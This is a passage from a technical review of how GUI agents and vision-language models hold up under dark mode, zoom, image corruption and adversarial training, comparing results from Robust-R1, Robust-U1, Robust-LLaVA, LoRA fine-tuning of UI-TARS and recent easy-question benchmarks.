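The evidence for that is thin, partly because the most striking contrast rests on few tasks. The phone tasks apparently cross seven kinds of noise with five apps and include 20 visual tasks. The two phone agents' losses of 12.5% and 62.5% would then be one and five tasks out of eight solved on the clean version.

### A replay program in dark mode

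The clearest example of a visual component failing without the task failing comes from a program with no vision-language model. *AppAgent-Claw* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that records a person doing a task on a Mac and repeats the clicks later. To find each target again, it tries three methods in order.

1. It takes the 96×96-pixel picture that it saved around the original click and looks for a match near the same spot.
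2. If that fails, it looks for a larger saved picture, 240×160 pixels, anywhere on the monitor.
3. If that fails too, it clicks at the same relative position as before, such as 30% of the way across the screen and 80% of the way down.

The first two methods normally score a match with a correlation between the saved picture *T* and a patch *I* of the current screen, and accept scores of at least 0.92:

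$$\frac{\sum (T-\bar T)(I-\bar I)}{\sqrt{\sum (T-\bar T)^2\,\sum (I-\bar I)^2}}$$

The bars denote averages over the patch. Halving the screen's contrast leaves this score at 1, because the pixel values in the two patches still rise and fall together. Inverting the screen changes the score to −1. A dark theme swaps light and dark for most text and backgrounds, so it should disrupt the matching almost as much as inversion does.

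Song and colleagues replayed three recorded tasks (in a notes app, a music player and the messaging app WeChat) three times under each of several conditions, for a total of 39 target searches per condition.

| Condition | Found by the small picture | Found by the larger picture | Found by position | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 74.4% | 12.8% | 12.8% | 9 of 9 |
| Dark mode | 0.0% | 5.1% | 94.9% | 9 of 9 |
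| Zoom inside the app | 76.9% | 15.4% | 7.7% | 9 of 9 |

Tested alone, the small-picture matching would have failed completely in dark mode, yet every run finished in about the same time as before. But it isn't clear how strictly the program confirmed that each click had worked. One of its optional checks looks for the next target's saved picture, and that check should also have failed in dark mode.

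The fallback worked because dark mode doesn't move anything, and the recordings and replays were made on the same computer with the same layout. In-app zoom barely affected the matching, possibly because it enlarges the document but doesn't change the toolbar buttons. If zoom had moved and resized the buttons, both kinds of picture matching could have failed, and the third method would have clicked where the buttons used to be. Wang and colleagues saw the same error in grounding models on zoomed-out pages.

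## Whether more robust vision-language models make more robust agents

The replay program got through dark mode by falling back on a saved position. A screenshot agent on an unfamiliar page has no saved position, so it depends on how well its model handles the changed image. Researchers have tried to make vision-language models more robust by training them on corrupted photographs and altered web pages, while general models keep improving without such training. Training on corrupted photographs has brought modest gains on photographs. Wang and colleagues' training on altered web pages did not help, and the newest models still make visual mistakes that extra reasoning does little to fix.

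### Teaching a model to diagnose or repair a picture

In *Robust-R1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a model to describe the damage in a picture before it answers a question about it. They took 11,000 items from A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs, and damaged each picture with random combinations of sixteen effects, including lens flare, motion blur, compression, darkness, noise and graffiti. For each item, GPT-4o then wrote a chain of reasoning in which it named the kinds of damage, rated their strength from 0 to 1, explained what they hide, reasoned about the picture as if it were undamaged, and reached a conclusion.

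Tang and colleagues first trained the model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to imitate a quarter of the training chains, then trained it on the rest with two rewards. The first scores its diagnosis. If the model names the right kind of damage and estimates its strength as *ŝ* when the true strength is *s*, it gets 1 − |*ŝ* − *s*|, so rating compression of strength 0.60 as 0.44 gets 0.84. It loses a point for naming a kind of damage that isn't there. The second reward is for reasoning of a suitable length, which is longer for worse damage. The image encoder was frozen, so its tokens did not change, and any improvement had to come from making better use of them.

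Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) next built *Robust-U1*, a system meant to repair the image itself. They started from BAGEL, an open model that can both read and produce images, and trained it in three stages.

1. The model sees damaged photographs from ImageNet-C and learns to draw the clean versions.
2. It earns rewards for restored pictures that resemble the originals in two ways. The first reward compares brightness (*l*), contrast (*c*) and structure (*s*) in each of *N* small patches. The second compares the features that a separate network, CLIP, extracts from the two pictures, to check that they show the same thing. If cos θ is the similarity of those features and α a constant, the rewards are

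$$R_{\text{pixel}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} l_i\,c_i\,s_i, \qquad R_{\text{meaning}} = e^{-\alpha(1-\cos\theta)}$$

3. It learns to answer questions with the damaged and the restored picture side by side.

### How much of the gain is robustness

On MMMB, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, Robust-U1 scored 83.18 at full corruption and Robust-R1 scored 75.35. Most of that difference comes from the models they were built on. The table shows scores in percent and the points lost between clean and fully corrupted pictures. MMStar and RealWorldQA are two other sets of picture questions.

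| Model | MMMB, clean | MMMB, full corruption | Loss on MMMB | Loss on MMStar | Loss on RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.60 | 74.50 | 6.10 | 6.07 | 4.57 |
| Robust-R1, built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 81.41 | 75.35 | 6.06 | 7.33 | 4.45 |
| BAGEL | 81.92 | 78.48 | 3.44 | 6.53 | 5.62 |
| Robust-U1, built on BAGEL | 84.75 | 83.18 | 1.57 | 3.33 | 5.35 |

Robust-R1 scores slightly higher than its starting model but loses about as much accuracy when the images get worse, so on these tests its training improved accuracy but not robustness. Robust-U1 does better, roughly halving BAGEL's loss on MMMB and MMStar, though not on RealWorldQA. On fully corrupted MMMB images it beats BAGEL by 4.7 points, but it already leads by 2.8 points on clean images.

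On R-Bench, a benchmark of corruptions introduced between the camera and the model, Robust-U1 scored 0.740 overall and BAGEL 0.577. The largest gain was in captioning, from 0.47 to 0.83 under mild damage and from 0.43 to 0.76 under severe damage. Because the gain was just as large under mild damage, it probably came more from learning the kind of caption that scores well on the benchmark than from recognizing what the damage obscures. Restoration does seem to matter, though. When the model reasoned without the restored image, its overall score fell to 0.662, which removed about half of its advantage over BAGEL.

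None of these benchmarks tests clicking or using an interface, and there is reason to doubt that the gains would carry over to interfaces. A model restores a damaged picture from the information left in it and from knowledge of what pictures usually look like. That knowledge can be enough to redraw a bus, but it helps little when a smeared menu label could be either of two common ones, because the model would draw one of them in sharp letters. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, BAGEL, before its extra training, restored a street scene incorrectly and then got the direction of a car wrong.

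The restored pictures are still rough. They average 21.5 decibels on the usual scale for pixel errors, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21 brightness levels out of 255, compared with about 49 for BAGEL before training. That error would do little harm to a picture of a bus, but it could matter in text with strokes one pixel wide.

Restoration might still help with a blurry remote desktop if the model were trained on screens. It would not help with a dark theme or browser zoom, which leave the image undamaged. Research on photo classifiers also gives little reason to expect broader benefits, since training on altered images helped mainly with corruptions that resembled the alterations.

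### Encoders trained on attacked images

Another way to harden a model is to replace its image encoder with one that has trained on attacks. For each training picture *x* with correct label *y*, a program searches for the altered picture *x′* that confuses the network most, without changing any pixel value by more than a small amount ε. The network then learns to get that picture right:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

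Here *f* is the network, θ its weights and *L* the measure of its error. A typical ε is 4 levels out of 255, too small a change for a person to notice.

In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) replaced LLaVA's CLIP encoder with such encoders. The gains under attack were very large. They then had the models caption photographs damaged by ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions. The table gives the percentage of the caption score lost between the mildest and the harshest severity. FARE and Sim-CLIP are CLIP encoders that were briefly trained on attacks, while the encoder in the last column had far more of this training, on a much larger set of images.

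| Corruption | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP | Large attack-trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 82.0 | 56.7 |
| Defocus blur | 26.6 | 61.4 | 59.7 | 45.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9 | 55.7 | 49.1 | 27.9 |
| Brightness | 3.9 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 7.2 |
| Pixelation | 7.6 | 14.2 | 13.0 | 8.7 |
| JPEG compression | 10.7 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
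| Average of all fifteen | 24.3 | 51.6 | 49.0 | 34.2 |

The ordinary encoder's performance dropped least on ten of the fifteen corruptions. The large attack-trained encoder did better on JPEG compression, frosted-glass blur, elastic distortion and two kinds of noise. Malik and colleagues present their encoder as more resilient to common corruptions, but this is true only in comparison with FARE and Sim-CLIP.

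A plausible cause of the collapse under reduced contrast is that an encoder that has learned to ignore changes of up to 4 levels will also ignore real detail that faint. If fading cuts a photograph's contrast to a twentieth, two regions that differed by 80 levels now differ by 4. Interface text is rarely affected, since even the very pale grey #E0E0E0 differs from white by 31 levels. But many interfaces mark the selected row with a tint only a few levels from the background, which such an encoder might not detect.

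The loss of reading ability is a bigger worry. On clean pictures from TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, LLaVA answered 44.1% of questions correctly with the ordinary encoder and 24.3% with the large attack-trained one. An agent that lost nearly half its ability to read would be useless at most tasks, however well it resisted attacks.

This cost seems avoidable. In their 2026 study, Malik and colleagues tested encoders trained on attacked web images and their captions, without the later ImageNet training that the 2025 encoders had gone through. LLaVA scored 39.0% on clean TextVQA pictures with an encoder the same size as the ordinary one, and 42.3% with a larger one. With the ordinary encoder, it scored 42.9% in the same study.

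The 2026 study also found that random noise defends against attacks. When Malik and colleagues added noise to attacked pictures just before an ordinary LLaVA model received them, its performance rose from near zero to about the level of the robust models. The same noise did little harm on clean pictures, though the defence fails against an attacker who knows exactly what noise the model will receive. An ordinary model can therefore tolerate random noise even if attacks defeat it completely, while a model that withstands attacks can lose nearly all its performance when a photograph fades. Resistance to attacks is a poor guide to resistance to ordinary damage, and because these tests all used photographs, they provide even less evidence about re-rendered screens.

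### Fine-tuning on altered web pages

Training on interfaces avoids relying on transfer from photographs to screens. Wang and colleagues tried it on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the specialised model that had lost the most accuracy on direct instructions at 70% page zoom. They generated 24,935 training examples from saved web pages with the same software they had used to make their test. Five eighths of the examples came from restyled pages, and an eighth each came from the original, zoomed and small-text versions. A stronger model, Holo2-30B, filtered out bad examples.

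They trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap method that leaves a model's weights as they are and adds a small correction to some of its large tables of numbers. If such a table *W* has *d* rows and *d* columns, the correction is the product of a *d* × *r* table *B* and an *r* × *d* table *A*:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The rank *r* limits how complicated the correction can be. Wang and colleagues used a rank of 8. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, that gives 64,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16 million in the table itself. In all, they trained 0.042% of the model's parameters, about three million out of roughly seven billion.

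They compared kinds of alteration, amounts of data (6,500 or 25,000 examples) and sources of data. To compare sources, they drew 25,000 ordinary examples from five public datasets. The table gives percent accuracy on the original pages, averaged over direct and relational instructions, and the percentage points lost at 70% zoom.

| Further training | Accuracy, original pages | Loss from zoom, direct instructions | Loss from zoom, relational instructions |
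|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 6,500 restyled pages | 63.1 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 6,500 zoomed and small-text pages | 63.1 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 6,500 pages, all alterations | 63.1 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 25,000 pages, all alterations, one pass | 62.9 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 25,000 pages, all alterations, three passes | 61.4 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 25,000 examples from public datasets | 62.9 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

No kind of training improved the average, and none reduced the loss from zoom by more than 0.1 points, even though the training pages used the same 70% zoom as the test. The model without further training lost 5.6 points on direct instructions here and 6.2 in the main comparison, so differences of half a point between rows mean little.

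Increasing the data to 25,000 examples lowered accuracy on zoomed pages with direct instructions from 85.3% to 77.2%, and accuracy on the desktop part of ScreenSpot-v2 by about six points. The table suggests that the drop on zoomed pages came from the model becoming worse at finding things in general rather than more sensitive to zoom, since its loss from zoom grew by only 0.3 points on direct instructions.

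Wang and colleagues think the model lost some of what it had learned, and that the small correction fit quirks of the artificial pages instead of making the model ignore differences in appearance. Rank 8 is a cautious setting, and they claim only that this common, low-compute recipe fails, not that training can't work.

The 25,000 new examples were also few compared with the 18.4 million interface elements UI-TARS had already trained on, about one for every 740. Robots train in varied simulators while they are still learning the skill. The closest equivalent for agents would be to vary themes and zoom throughout the original training, which these experiments did not test.

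### What heavy interface training did to UI-TARS

UI-TARS-1.5 was trained on about 50 billion tokens of interface data. On direct instructions, its lead over Qwen2.5-VL shrank from about four points on ordinary pages to about one at 70% zoom, possibly because most of what it learned from the extra training applied to pages at normal size.

That reading is weakly supported. About 13% of each model's answers flipped between the two versions of the 390 pages, which gives each loss a standard error of nearly two points. The difference between the two losses (6.2 points for UI-TARS and 3.3 for Qwen2.5-VL) is little more than its own standard error. Scores on ordinary grounding tests rise with each stage of training, from Qwen2.5-VL to UI-TARS to GTA1. The loss from zoom on direct instructions shows no trend, since GTA1 lost only 3.6 points. On relational instructions the loss grows at each stage,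 from 4.9 to 5.4 to 7.9 points, but a rise of three points could be due to chance.

The kind of training may matter more than the amount. Wang and colleagues point out that models are usually trained to reproduce the text of a correct answer, where a click is just a few digits. By that standard, writing 912 instead of 512 for a coordinate isn't necessarily a bigger error than writing 513, although 513 lands on the right button and 912 lands across the screen. A reward for clicks treats every point inside the target's box as correct and every point outside as wrong. GTA1, trained with such rewards, got nearly twice as many relational instructions right as UI-TARS. That is encouraging for spatial skill, but GTA1's loss from zoom shows that the skill doesn't automatically carry over when the scale changes.

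Many of the failures had little to do with how an element looked. Wang and colleagues sorted typical failures into eight kinds, and only one of these, in which a model mistook a pale button for a search box, comes from superficial appearance. Position errors were the most common. In one case, the model correctly wrote that the "Notifications" option was in the left sidebar, just below "Privacy and data", and then clicked somewhere else. In another, it clicked the words "First Name" instead of the empty box beneath them. In a third, it described the Verizon image as being at the bottom of the product details, and that wording led it to click a different image at the bottom of the screen. A clearer image, or an encoder that handled corrupted images better, would not have prevented any of these errors.

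### Easy questions for the newest models

Stronger models may make agents more robust even if neither kind of special training has been shown to help. Tests of simple visual skills provide the best recent evidence of what today's leading models still get wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each made up of a seed question and three variations that change its wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

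The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right on repeated tries and across a whole family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%.

If that standard means sixteen correct answers (four variants, four tries each), a model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would pass only 61% of the families. The five models passed far more than that, so their errors must be concentrated in a few families. For an agent, this would be the milder of the patterns considered earlier, with repeated failures on some tasks and steady success on the rest. But the pass rate combines repeated tries with changed questions, so we can't tell from it how much the variations alone lower accuracy.

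The exam's questions are also skewed towards known weaknesses. A seed question qualified only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four tries. The scores are therefore a poor estimate of how often models fail at simple questions in general, but they help show which kinds remain difficult.

Failures of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with perception than with text. Saxena and colleagues found the same on corrupted photographs, where models that reason at length lost as much performance as ordinary ones.

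*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive judgements about pictures, has similar findings. It classifies 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models and attributes 53% of them to perception, 41% to inferences about things the picture doesn't show, and 5% to faulty logic. The most common single cause, at 21%, was overlooking a decisive visual cue. On a screen, such a cue could be a greyed-out button or the small dot that marks unsaved changes.

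Progress in perception is also uneven. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides human visual perception into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of them but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception, which an agent would seem to need when a theme changes. The best score for recognising text was 45.3%, far below what such models achieve on ordinary text, so the items must be unusually hard. Before GPT-6 Astra was added, eight models had all failed the same 16% of the 2,876 items in all three runs. Switching to a competitor's model won't remove a weakness that both models share.

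An agent faces conditions that these questions leave out. Kelly and colleagues used only single questions with text answers so that the results would reflect the model and not the tools around it. A model never has to return the point to click, act on a screen that its own last click has changed, or recover from a mistake. The variations in a family also don't change display settings, so a model could pass every family and still miss small targets at 70% zoom.

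Results from agents and grounding models give mixed support to the idea that general progress in models makes agents more robust. With the hardest headset, Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded about three times as often as the open models on photographs of phone screens. In RealGUINoise, however, the two phone agents whose results under noise differed threefold both used GPT-5.5, so a strong model did not guarantee a robust agent.

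Cheaper models need separate testing because the scores of leading models don't show how consistent cheaper ones will be. In Humanity's First Exam, twelve representative models scored from 18.6% to 92.4% under the strict standard, although nearly all of them could solve almost every family at least once. This matters for agents because they call their model at every step, which gives developers a strong reason to choose a fast, cheap one.
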